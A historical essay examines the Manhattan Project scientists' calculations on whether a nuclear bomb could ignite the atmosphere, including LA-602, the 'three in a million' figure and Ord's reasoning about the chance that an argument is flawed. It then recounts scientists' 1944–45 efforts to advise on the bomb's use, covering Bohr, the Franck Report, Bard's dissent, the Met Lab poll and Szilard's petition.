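The only detailed calculation that survives in full is a Los Alamos report numbered LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin. Popular accounts sometimes place it six months before the Trinity test. In fact it carries the date of August 1946, thirteen months after the test, so nobody can have relied on it in July 1945. The evidence for earlier work is much thinner:

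| Date | Work on the question | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1942 | Bethe's estimate at Berkeley | Bethe's recollections |
| 1943 | A report by Konopinski and Teller | References to it in other documents |
| 1945, shortly before Trinity | Richard Hamming checks someone's calculation | Hamming's recollection |
| March 1946 | Bethe's article for the public | The full text |
| August 1946 | LA-602 | The full text, in a poor scan |

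Bethe told Horgan that Konopinski wrote one or two very good papers at Los Alamos that settled the question. Bethe may have meant the missing 1943 report or LA-602, or both. He was sure the answer was absolutely clear before the test.

Hamming, a mathematician at Los Alamos, remembered less certainty. In his account, quoted in *Sorcerer's Apprentices*, shortly before the test somebody asked him to check some calculations, and he planned to hand them to a subordinate. When he learned that they concerned the probability that the bomb would ignite the whole atmosphere, he decided to check them himself. The next day he reported that the mathematics was apparently in order.

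In October 1945, Teller wrote to Fermi that there was not the remotest possibility of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air. He thought the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the physicists' conclusions then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb and had a motive to make it look safe by comparison, but he was right about how little the physicists had measured. Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody had experimental data on how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not rule out ignition on experimental grounds. Bethe and his colleagues went into the test relying on a strong theoretical argument, which they had probably written down by 1943.

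### The argument of LA-602

For a reaction to spread, fusion must add energy to each newly heated region of air faster than the region loses it. LA-602 compares the gain with the loss at every temperature, following a policy of "exaggerating the dangers" wherever the facts were uncertain.

To calculate the gain, the authors first had to choose a reaction. Nitrogen was the main concern because it is abundant and its nuclei are less stable than those of oxygen or argon. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse in several ways, but the authors assumed that every fusion produced magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and released 17.7 million electron volts (MeV). A rarer outcome releases more energy, but as a gamma ray, which would leave the area without heating the air.

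Next they needed the cross section for fusion. As nobody had measured it, they used the size of the nuclei themselves, about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). This amounts to assuming that any two nitrogen nuclei that touch will fuse. In one version of the calculation they kept the figure at 2 barns at all speeds. In the other they let it fall for slower collisions, following George Gamow's formula for the chance that a nucleus gets through the electrical repulsion. The energy gained per nucleus per second is then

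gain = ½ × *N* × ⟨σ*v*⟩ × 17.7 MeV,

where *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹, and ⟨σ*v*⟩ is the cross section multiplied by the speed of the collision, averaged over all the speeds present at that temperature. The half is there because each fusion uses up two nuclei.

The heated air loses energy through its electrons. At these temperatures, atoms separate into bare nuclei and free electrons. Fusion energy spreads among the nuclei first and passes more slowly to the electrons, because a heavy particle gives up little energy when it hits a very light one. Electrons deflected by nuclei emit X-rays called bremsstrahlung (German for "braking radiation"), which carry the energy away because air is transparent to them. For each temperature of the nuclei, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calculates the temperature at which the electrons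 radiate energy as fast as they receive it, and takes that rate as the loss. A region large enough to trap its own radiation would not change the result, because filling it with radiation at the same temperature would take far more energy than the reaction could supply.

The loss exceeded the gain at every temperature. The ratio of loss to gain, which the authors called the safety factor, is large at low temperatures, where few nuclei collide hard enough to fuse, and shrinks as the air gets hotter. According to the legible text of the abstract in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, it falls to about 1.6 just beyond a temperature of 10 MeV. The authors described this as the only disquieting feature of their result.

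Physicists state such temperatures as energies, and 10 MeV corresponds to about 116 billion degrees. At that temperature, with the cross section fixed at 2 barns, the formula gives an energy gain of about 1.3 MeV per nitrogen nucleus every microsecond, and the electrons would radiate away at least 1.6 times as much. The gain would match the loss only if the true cross section were about 3.2 barns, which is more than the size of the nuclei allows, on the paper's reasoning. A safety factor of 1.6 would still be uncomfortably small if a bomb could heat the air that much.

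The paper also considered whether other reactions could add to the energy gain. An explosion over the sea would throw up steam, whose hydrogen could react with nitrogen, but the paper estimated that the cross section for this could not exceed about 1 barn. The fragments of the first fusions might also hit fresh nitrogen and release more energy. The cross sections for these reactions had been measured in the laboratory, at least for neutrons and alpha particles, and peaked at about an eighth of a barn.

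### The volume of air a bomb would have to heat

A bomb would also have to heat a large volume of air. The alpha particles from nitrogen fusion carry much of the energy, and in air this hot they travel about 57 metres before transferring it to the air. If the heated sphere is much smaller than that, the particles escape and the sphere cools. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" therefore considers what it would take to heat a sphere with a radius of 57 metres to 10 MeV.

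This can be checked from the paper's inputs. The sphere contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei, and at a temperature of 10 MeV each has an average energy of 15 MeV, for a total of 6 × 10³² MeV. A kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV if every nucleus in it splits. Heating the sphere would therefore take about 1.2 million kilograms of fissile material at perfect efficiency, and more once the electrons' share of the energy is included. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" puts the share of a bomb's energy that would heat the air in this way at one per cent at most. The Trinity bomb split about a kilogram of plutonium, so at that share it fell short by a factor of roughly 100 million.

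Fusion into carbon and oxygen, the reaction that Bethe remembered Teller describing in 1942, would need a smaller sphere, about 7 metres in radius, because those nuclei carry more charge than alpha particles and stop sooner. This would reduce the fissile material needed to a little over two tons at perfect efficiency, or more than 200 tons if one per cent of the energy heated the air. But this reaction releases only about 10.5 MeV, so the energy lost to radiation would exceed the energy released by a wider margin.

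If a bomb were big enough to heat the larger sphere, the air would also lose energy in another way. X-rays escape from a small ball of hot air without hitting anything, but in a large one many of them strike fast electrons on the way out and take energy from them, a form of Compton scattering, so more of the heat turns into radiation. This loss grows with the size of the hot region, and the authors calculated that it would stop a spreading reaction within a few hundred metres.

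"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", a 1946 Los Alamos report, concluded that it was unreasonable to expect nitrogen fusion to spread, and that unlimited spread was even less likely. It also mentioned a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and warned that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. Its last sentence called further work highly desirable because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

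The danger was much more remote than the safety factor of 1.6 suggests, because that figure applies above 100 billion degrees and no bomb heats the surrounding air to anywhere near that temperature. Bethe (1946) explained why in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March. A bomb's casing, firing mechanism and other inert parts weigh many times as much as its fissile material, and they absorb heat before it reaches the air, which warms to about a million degrees. The centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million degrees, and even there the most likely reactions between hydrogen and carbon take millions of years. Bethe put this at least a factor of 10¹⁴ away from an explosion. Stars keep burning only because their radiation takes so long to escape. He judged existing bombs "safe by enormous margins", but added that any improved design would need its own detailed study before a test.

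### Measurements after the war

The further work began in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen, oxygen and similar nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who made the measurements, recalled that nobody told them directly what the data was for. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion turned out to be less likely than Konopinski, Teller and Marvin had assumed. They also note that a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees, and at that temperature nitrogen nuclei move far too slowly for any significant number to overcome their mutual repulsion.

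By their account, the worry lasted throughout the weapons tests because the bombs kept getting bigger and some exploded under water, which is denser than air and contains more hydrogen. The Soviet Union's 50-megaton test in 1961 showed that even an explosion some 2,500 times as large as Trinity did not create the conditions for ignition. LA-602 stayed secret until 1973, according to Nautilus, or 1979, according to Wiescher and Langanke.

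In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated what it would take to make a planet's air or water explode. They found that nothing could do it on Earth. If the oceans contained twenty times as much deuterium as they do, a bomb of 20 million megatons might be enough to make them explode. That is 400,000 times the yield of the Soviet Union's 50-megaton bomb.

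### Three in a million

Many accounts say the physicists put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. The number comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *American Weekly* in 1959, after interviewing Compton. In the version people usually quote, three in a million was the limit above which Compton would have stopped the project, and the calculated chance came out slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Compton's number is the origin of the "Compton constant", a proposed measure of the risk from AI.

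No known calculation produced either figure. LA-602 compares two rates of energy flow and does not contain a probability. Converting a safety factor of 1.6 into a probability would require further assumptions about how far each input might be wrong. When an article in 1975 revived the story, Bethe answered that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. He saw ignition as a question of what the laws of physics allow, not of probability. Compton had died in 1962, so he could not settle the matter.

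Hamming's memory complicates Bethe's account, because Hamming too said that the calculation he checked was about a probability. Somebody at Los Alamos may have tried to estimate one in 1945, or Hamming, recalling the episode long afterwards, may have used the word loosely. It is impossible to tell which without the paper he checked.

Fermi's wagers are even weaker evidence of real doubt. Just before the Trinity test, he offered to take bets on whether the bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, and reportedly on whether it would destroy the whole world or only New Mexico. Bethe said he did it to relieve the tension, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* likewise treats the bets as a joke among physicists who already thought ignition impossible. But James Conant, Vannevar Bush's deputy, was so stunned by the length of the flash that he thought for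 an instant the atmosphere had caught fire, as people around him had joked a few minutes earlier. Conant was a chemist by training and had not done the calculations. Bethe told Horgan that he never thought about the atmosphere that morning. He was worried about the initiator, a part he had helped design that supplied the first neutrons, because the bomb would fizzle if it failed.

### Who checked the answer

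In 1942 the project handled Teller's question well in several ways. Nobody told him to keep quiet. A leading expert on fusion examined the question straight away, and it reached Compton, a senior official who said he was willing to stop the work. Others kept working on it for years, and their answer was correct.

But everyone who checked the calculation was working on the bomb or closely tied to the project. Ord notes that wartime secrecy ruled out outside review, so the calculation got less external checking than an ordinary academic paper does. He also thinks the physicists were open to motivated reasoning because they wanted their country to have the weapon, and he doubts that a few scientists from one nation should have decided for everybody that the checking was good enough. He suggests that, without breaking secrecy, the project could have appointed a "red team" to make the best possible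 case against going ahead, or had a second group of physicists analyse the problem separately to see whether they found the same reasons for thinking it safe.

Bethe's recollections support part of this criticism. He said Compton made those remarks to Buck because he had never seen Bethe's calculations, or Konopinski's much better ones, and so had never stopped worrying. If he was right, Oppenheimer crossed half the country to warn an official who never saw the calculations that addressed the warning. It would have been easy to send them to Compton, who was cleared for the project's secrets and knew as much as anyone alive about how radiation scatters from electrons.

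Scientists outside the project could object only after the war. Early in 1946, when three bombs had already exploded in the air and the US Navy was preparing to explode one under water, the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe about the danger of fusion in the sea. Bridgman, who won the Nobel Prize later that year for his work on high pressures, admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He wrote that, to an outsider, the argument for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak. He mainly feared that the public would turn against science if it later learned that the scientists had been careless.

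### The chance that the argument is wrong

A general version of Bridgman's worry appears in Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. When experts calculate that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance of happening, they have really calculated its chance on the assumption that their argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe, A the statement that the argument is sound, and ¬A the statement that it is not. The full probability is

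P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A).

The first term is the experts' figure, slightly reduced. The second is the chance that they have made a serious mistake, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if they have.

Compton's number shows how much the second term can matter. Suppose the calculated risk is 3 in a million, the chance of a serious flaw is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is 1 in 100. Then

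P(X) = 0.000003 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000013,

or about 13 in a million. Only the first of these three numbers has any connection with the history, and a weak one. Still, 10 of the 13 come from the possibility of a mistake. Refining the original calculation would hardly reduce the total, while an independent check might reduce it a lot.

One in 1,000 may understate how often the experts make mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get. They also cite hospital studies in which 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses were wrong. Neither figure is strong evidence of how often Bethe made mistakes, and Ord and colleagues accept that the hard sciences may be more reliable. Their breakdown of errors is more useful here. An argument can fail because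 its theory is wrong, its model leaves out something important, or its calculation contains a slip. Hamming's check of the arithmetic in 1945 could catch only a slip, not a reaction that Teller or Konopinski had overlooked.

When the stated risk is already close to zero, nearly any correction for doubt about the argument raises it, because it has almost no room to fall. Ord and colleagues argue that the formula need not forbid every action, even though no argument is certain, because a second, independent argument reduces the risk from a flawed argument. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. With the same numbers as before, the second term falls from 10 in a million to 0.01 in a million.

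By 1946 physicists had argued that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere because radiation would carry away the heat, the bomb could not heat enough air, and the same elements do not explode in stars. These arguments were not fully independent, because the same few people made them and relied on much of the same theory. Bethe considered the comparison with stars supplementary, since physicists' knowledge of temperatures inside stars was also theoretical.

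While physicists were relying on an unmeasured cross section for nitrogen, they badly underestimated one for hydrogen. In 1943 a team at Purdue University fired tritium, the heaviest isotope of hydrogen, at deuterium and found a very large cross section. One member of the team recalled that for a time Bethe "simply did not believe our results". More accurate measurements at Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946 showed that, at the energies that matter for a bomb, deuterium fuses with tritium about a hundred times as readily as with itself. Chadwick and colleagues trace this to a resonance, an energy at which two nuclei combine unusually easily, and say that nobody could have predicted it without measurements. In his 1946 article, Bethe called an unknown resonance the greatest danger in such estimates, but said that even the strongest possible resonance would leave a chain reaction many powers of ten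 out of reach.

### Castle Bravo and the size of the margin

Nuclear weapons scientists made a serious mistake of this kind in Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. The bomb's fuel contained two isotopes of lithium. Its designers at Los Alamos expected lithium-6 to contribute to the explosion and lithium-7 to stay inert. But fast neutrons split the lithium-7 and produced tritium, which fused, and lithium-7 ended up contributing more energy than lithium-6. Ord gives the predicted yield as 5 megatons, and Ord and colleagues give it as 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons. A newspaper report from that April, cited in the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*, put the expected yield at four to six megatons and the actual yield at about fourteen. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the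 fishermen died.

In the terms of *Probing the Improbable*, this was a failure of the model, because the designers understood the theory well enough but left out a reaction that turned out to dominate. They had more time and knowledge of fusion than the Berkeley group had in 1942, and they knew that a mistake could kill people. Ord argues that the chance of a major error should be below one per cent before we risk humanity's survival. He is not sure that the wartime calculation met that standard, given that many of the same institutions later got a comparable problem wrong.

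A disaster would have taken a far larger error at Trinity than at Castle Bravo, where a factor of three was enough. Going by the figures in LA-602, the Trinity bomb fell short of the necessary energy by a factor of about 100 million, and even if it had supplied enough, radiation would have carried energy away faster than the reaction produced it. Castle Bravo is good evidence that P(¬A), the chance of a flaw, was well above zero. It is much weaker evidence about P(X | ¬A), the chance that a flaw would have ended the world, because most mistakes that physicists make would not have made up so large a shortfall. If that chance was 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, the total in the earlier example drops from 13 in a million to 3.1 in a million.

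A reader who trusts Bethe's physics will put the risk at Trinity close to zero, and later measurements support that estimate. Ord's complaint about the procedure still holds, because a separate group could have checked the physics with little effort. Konopinski, Teller and Marvin set out the whole argument in a short report, and three years passed between Teller's question and the test.

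## Scientists' advice on using the bomb, 1944 to 1945

In October 1941, Vannevar Bush told President Roosevelt that scientists in Britain advised their government on how to use a bomb as well as how to build one. American scientists did not advise on its use, and Roosevelt decided to keep it that way. He reserved policy for himself and five others. *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (Stimson, 1947) lists them as Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Stimson, General George Marshall, Bush and James Conant. Ord reports that Bush then told the atomic scientists not to consider, discuss or suggest policy. Bush's diaries show that he did this partly to silence Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton.

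Bush also had a practical reason. He ran a large organisation that received a flood of proposals, all supposedly vital to the war, and he thought it would stop working if people could change its policy by going around it. When Lawrence pressed him about fission earlier that year, Bush answered that he was "running the show" and that Lawrence could use the internal procedure or stay outside, according to Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021). Ord considers the exclusion a large mistake, because the politicians spent little time on the subject and scientists did much of the best thinking about it. He suggests that the government could have commissioned written advice without having to follow it, as it did with the RAND research institute during the Cold War. Instead, scientists took up the question on their own initiative, mostly without knowing what officials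 had already planned.

### Bohr's proposal to tell the Soviet Union

In 1944 Niels Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark the year before, urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, so that Stalin would enter the postwar talks as a partner rather than a rival with his own bomb. In a memorandum quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), he argued that countries were unlikely to make the necessary concessions without a guarantee of "common security against dangers of unprecedented acuteness". He thought friendships between scientists in different countries could provide the first unofficial contacts.

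Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, described Bohr's ideas to Roosevelt that March. According to johnw's *The Thinkability of Nuclear Weapons*, Roosevelt said the question had worried him sick and that Bohr should try the ideas on Winston Churchill. Bohr went to London, where Churchill angrily rejected them. In August Bohr met Roosevelt, who said he had read the memorandum, agreed that the Allies should approach the Soviets, and expected Churchill to come around. But a month later Roosevelt and Churchill signed a secret agreement at Hyde Park, New York. According to Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, they agreed to keep the project absolutely secret, continue developing nuclear weapons after the war, and put Bohr under surveillance. Churchill told his science adviser, Frederick Lindemann, to whom Szilard had proposed secrecy in 1935, that Bohr "ought to be confined" or at least made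 to see that he was close to "mortal crimes".

When Albert Einstein heard of this failure, he suggested that he and Bohr themselves inform leading scientists in the key countries. Bohr refused to break wartime security rules, the CERN Courier reports.

Ord points out that the Allies had little to lose by telling Stalin about the project, because his spies had been sending him details of it since 1941. Churchill did not know about the spying, so as far as he knew, telling Stalin would have meant giving away a decisive secret for a promise of goodwill. It is also unclear what Stalin would have done if the Allies had officially told him what he already knew from espionage, but he would at least have had one less reason to conclude that they were hiding the weapon from him.

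Bush and Conant made some of the same points from inside the government. On 30 September 1944 they sent Stimson a memorandum that warned about hydrogen bombs, the limits of secrecy and a possible arms race, and called for international exchange of information and inspection. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, notes that two historians trace the memorandum to Bush and Conant's alarm at Roosevelt's "cavalier" belief that the United States and Britain could keep a monopoly. Szilard may have influenced them. He had spent a whole day discussing international control with Bush that March, and The Nuclear World's *Scientists and Politicians* credits the conversation with prompting Bush and Conant to propose policies of their own.

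### Szilard's visit to Byrnes

Szilard did not yet oppose using the bomb. Two months before that conversation with Bush, he had feared that the public would not accept international control unless it had seen what the weapon could do. By the spring of 1945, with Germany close to defeat, he wanted to prevent the bomb's use on Japan and wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt. Compton, his superior, told him he hoped the memorandum would reach the President. Less than five minutes after Szilard returned to his office, a colleague told him that Roosevelt had died.

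Szilard knew many people who knew Roosevelt but nobody close to Harry Truman, the new President, so he got a White House appointment through acquaintances of Truman's in Kansas City. Truman did not see him but sent him to the South Carolina home of James Byrnes, who would soon be Secretary of State. Szilard argued against using the bomb, warned of an arms race, and proposed that a group of scientists advise the Cabinet directly. Byrnes later wrote that Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking" had made an unfavourable impression on him. By Szilard's account, Byrnes said that Congress would want to know what it had got for the two billion dollars spent.

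Byrnes already sat on the Interim Committee, which Stimson set up in May 1945 to advise him and the President on atomic policy. Its other members included Bush, Conant and Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy. A Scientific Panel of Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Lawrence and Compton advised the committee. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves, who attended several meetings, later said that the committee existed less to give advice than to show that the War Department had not decided alone.

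The committee met on 31 May and 1 June, and by the end of the second meeting it had concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Its members agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant that employed many workers and was closely surrounded by their houses. Compton briefed the Met Lab in Chicago on 2 June. According to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, the scientists there responded by preparing a "second opinion".

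### The argument of the Franck Report

James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist and refugee from Germany, chaired the committee that wrote the second opinion. The other members were Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Szilard. Rabinowitch drafted the text and later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), dated 11 June, disclaimed any authority on national policy. The committee said it felt obliged to speak because it knew of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind.

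The Franck Report first considered how the United States might try to stay safe on its own. The country could not rely on secrecy, because British scientists already knew most of its discoveries, Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940, and the project's own scientists would scatter to universities in peacetime. It could not corner the uranium supply, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and was bound to have some. Building more bombs than its rivals would not protect it from a surprise attack, and might tempt a rival afraid of being outgunned to strike first.

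The United States was especially exposed to such an attack because its people and industry were concentrated in a few large cities. Franck and colleagues expected that within ten years, a bomb weighing less than a ton could destroy more than ten square miles. An attacker with ten tons of nuclear explosive could destroy at least 500 square miles. That is a tiny share of the country, but they thought an attacker could easily pick a hundred five-square-mile areas whose loss would cripple it. The only defence they could see, apart from an agreement between nations, was to disperse the cities.

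Franck and colleagues argued that an agreement would need inspection, since no country could stake its existence on the signatures of others, and enough trust for governments to let inspectors in. That trust would suffer if the United States secretly built the bomb and suddenly dropped it on a city, because others would hardly believe that it wanted to abolish the weapon. The group therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations (then the wartime alliance). Afterwards the United States could offer to renounce the weapon if others accepted controls.

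The Franck Report did not rule out using the bomb on Japan. It said the United States might still do so after a demonstration if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or evacuate a named area. It also addressed the objection that Congress would want a return on the money spent on the bomb. The report replied that the country had large stocks of poison gas it did not use, and that polls suggested the public would disapprove of using gas even to shorten the war.

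Franck and his colleagues also had a less well-known fallback. If international control was unlikely, they thought, the case for using the bomb early was even weaker, because a race would start "not later than the morning after" its first appearance. They thought the United States should then put off even a demonstration and build up its stockpile while other countries started late, working from guesswork and unsure that a bomb was possible. Franck and his colleagues acknowledged that Congress might not pay for further work on a weapon the public had never heard of, and that other governments might find out anyway and trust the United States less for having hidden it.

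The argument led to the same immediate conclusion, no surprise attack on Japan, whether or not readers believed in international control. But it supported a demonstration only if they did. Otherwise it supported keeping the bomb secret, which would have been hard to do for long in a country where more than a hundred thousand people had worked on the project.

### The censored passages

In January 1946, Rabinowitch asked the government to release the Franck Report, and the Manhattan Project gave him a list of eight changes to make first. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, compares the original and censored versions. Some cuts concerned thorium, another possible source of bomb material, which Groves was secretly trying to buy up. The censors also changed a comparison with the German rocket bomb from "a million times more destructive" to a thousand times, probably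 to avoid hinting at the hydrogen bomb.

The censors also cut passages that contained no technical secrets. They removed the statement that the way the bomb was first revealed might be of "fateful importance", the warning that a surprise attack could destroy all chance of agreement, and the closing appeal to treat the bomb's use as a matter of long-range policy. They changed a line against leaving the decision to "military tacticians alone" into one about "considerations, merely, of military tactics". They obliterated one sentence so thoroughly that Wellerstein could not read it until he found an original copy in 2014. In it, the committee feared that early unannounced use might cause other nations to "regard us as a nascent Germany", though Wellerstein is not completely sure of the word "nascent".

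In May 1946, while the United States was debating how to control atomic energy, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published a milder version of the Franck Report than the one Franck had taken to Washington.

### How the forecasts turned out

Franck and colleagues correctly estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. According to Stanford University Press' *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, most experts expected it to take four or five years, with Bush and Groves as prominent exceptions. Britain's test in 1952 also fits the forecast by Franck and colleagues that other countries might have bombs within ten years. They expected rivals to draw even with the United States in eight to ten years. By Ord's dates, the Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb in 1955, three years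 after the United States, but it took much longer to catch up in number of weapons. Espionage, which the Franck report did not mention, helped the Soviet Union move this quickly.

The Franck Report underestimated the bomb. Its original text put a weapon equal to 20,000 tons of TNT, able to destroy about three square miles, ten years away. Five weeks after the report, the Trinity test released roughly that much energy, and the smaller Hiroshima explosion destroyed more than four square miles. The edited text, published as *The "Franck Report"*, replaces "ten years hence" with "at present". The report also wrongly predicted that thorium would become an important bomb material.

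They also doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight. Japan surrendered within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, but the Soviet Union had also declared war on it that week, and historians still disagree about how much each event contributed. Their central prediction, that a surprise attack would ruin the chances of an agreement, is harder to check. The later attempt at international control failed, but nobody can know whether it would have succeeded after a demonstration.

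### The reply from the Scientific Panel

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. One of Stimson's aides falsely told him that the Secretary was out of town, so he left it with an assistant, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton attached a note criticising the committee for not mentioning that using the bomb would probably save lives, or that without its use the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring. It is uncertain whether Stimson read the report. Rabinowitch later said it felt as though a "soundproof wall" surrounded the scientists.

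Four days after Franck's visit, the Scientific Panel submitted its own advice at the Interim Committee's request. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) reported that some of their fellow scientists wanted a purely technical demonstration, while others wanted the military use most likely to bring surrender. The panel sided with the second group, writing that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use." It added that scientists had no special competence in political, social or military problems.

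The panel and the Franck committee judged a demonstration by different standards. Franck's group wanted one that would make a treaty possible, whether or not it impressed Tokyo. The panel asked whether a demonstration would end the war, and decided that it could propose none likely to do so. Its only comment bearing on a treaty was that some thought military use would improve international prospects, and that it leaned toward their view. It did not discuss Franck's fallback of keeping silent.

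The panel did recommend telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb beforehand and inviting their suggestions, which was close to what Bohr had proposed. On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed its recommendation to use the bomb without warning. It also agreed that Truman should mention the weapon to Stalin when they met at Potsdam in July.

### The case against a demonstration

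Members of the Interim Committee had already discussed a demonstration over lunch on 31 May. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, records their objections. The bomb might be a dud. If the United States announced the place in advance, the Japanese might shoot down the aircraft or move American prisoners of war into the area. If the demonstration failed to persuade Japan to surrender, a later attack would no longer come as a shock.

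The worries about the aircraft and the prisoners apply to an announced explosion over Japan, but not to one on a neutral island. The risk of a dud was a stronger objection, because a failure in front of invited witnesses might have encouraged Japan to fight on. When the panel replied in June, nobody had tested either design. The Trinity test a month later removed most of the doubt about the plutonium bomb, but the uranium bomb remained untested.

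The United States also had very few bombs. On 24 July, Truman received a telegram at Potsdam, which Wellerstein reproduces in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, giving the expected supply of plutonium bombs: one around 6 August, a second around 24 August, perhaps three in September, and seven or more in December. There was also one uranium bomb. If the United States had used the first plutonium bomb for a demonstration, it would have had only the uranium bomb until the second plutonium bomb was ready two and a half weeks later.

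It was also reasonable to doubt that Japan's leaders would surrender after watching an explosion that killed nobody. They did not surrender in the three days after the bombing of Hiroshima. The Emperor decided to accept the Allied terms only at conferences on 9 and 14 August, after the Soviet Union had entered the war and a second bomb had fallen. This delay is perhaps the best evidence for the panel's judgment, although the panel could not have known of it in June.

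People were dying in the war every day, so the longer the delay, the more lives would have been lost. The very large casualty estimates people usually cite are for the planned invasion of Japan, which was not due until November. A demonstration in early August would have left time for atomic attacks before then, so the deaths caused by the delay would have been those from a few weeks of continued fighting and bombing, not those from an invasion.

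Some scientists, including Compton in his note and Edward Teller in early July, argued that using the bomb would make a later nuclear war less likely. But most of the atomic scientists believed it would set a precedent for using such weapons. Ord thinks both effects were probably real and cannot tell which was stronger.

### Bard's dissent

Warning Japan was an alternative that would not have used up a bomb. Bard (1945) proposed a warning in *Memorandum on the Use of S-1 Bomb* on 27 June, after attending the Interim Committee's discussions. He wanted to give Japan two or three days' notice, partly because of America's reputation for fair play. He also suspected that the Japanese government was looking for an opportunity to surrender. He suggested that American envoys meet Japanese representatives somewhere on the China coast after the Potsdam conference, tell them about the bomb and Russia's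 position, and pass on any assurances the President was willing to give about the Emperor.

Bard thought nobody in the country could estimate well how likely this was to work, and that "the only way to find out is to try it out." If the approach had failed, the United States would have lost a few days and some of the surprise. The government made no such approach. On 26 July the Potsdam Declaration demanded unconditional surrender and threatened destruction, without mentioning an atomic bomb or the Emperor.

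### The Met Lab poll and the petition

On 12 July Farrington Daniels, the director of the Met Lab, polled 150 of its scientists at Compton's request. They chose among five courses:

| Course | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender soonest at least cost in American lives | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
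| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it in the war | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in the war | 3 | 2% |

Only 19 of the 150 opposed any military use in the war, and 23 wanted the bomb used in whatever way was most effective militarily. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was also the least clear. It could mean exploding a bomb over an empty bay or a naval base, or destroying one city and then pausing. Compton told the Army that the result matched his own preference, and took it as support for the course the government was following. But if the 69 who chose this option meant an explosion that would spare a city, 127 of the 150 wanted either a harmless display first or no military use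 at all.

Szilard was by then circulating a petition to the President. The first version, dated 3 July 1945 and reproduced in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), asked Truman not to use atomic bombs in the present phase of the war, and 59 people at the Met Lab signed it. Szilard pointed out in a cover letter of 4 July to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos that many people condemned Germans for failing to protest against the Nazis' immoral acts.

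Szilard then softened the text to attract more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), was dated 17 July and signed by Szilard and 69 others. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused. Even then, it asked him to consider the moral responsibilities before deciding. The signers included Eugene Wigner and the director of the biology division, as well as junior chemists, research assistants and a technician. Szilard and Nickson were the only two of the Franck Report's seven authors to sign.

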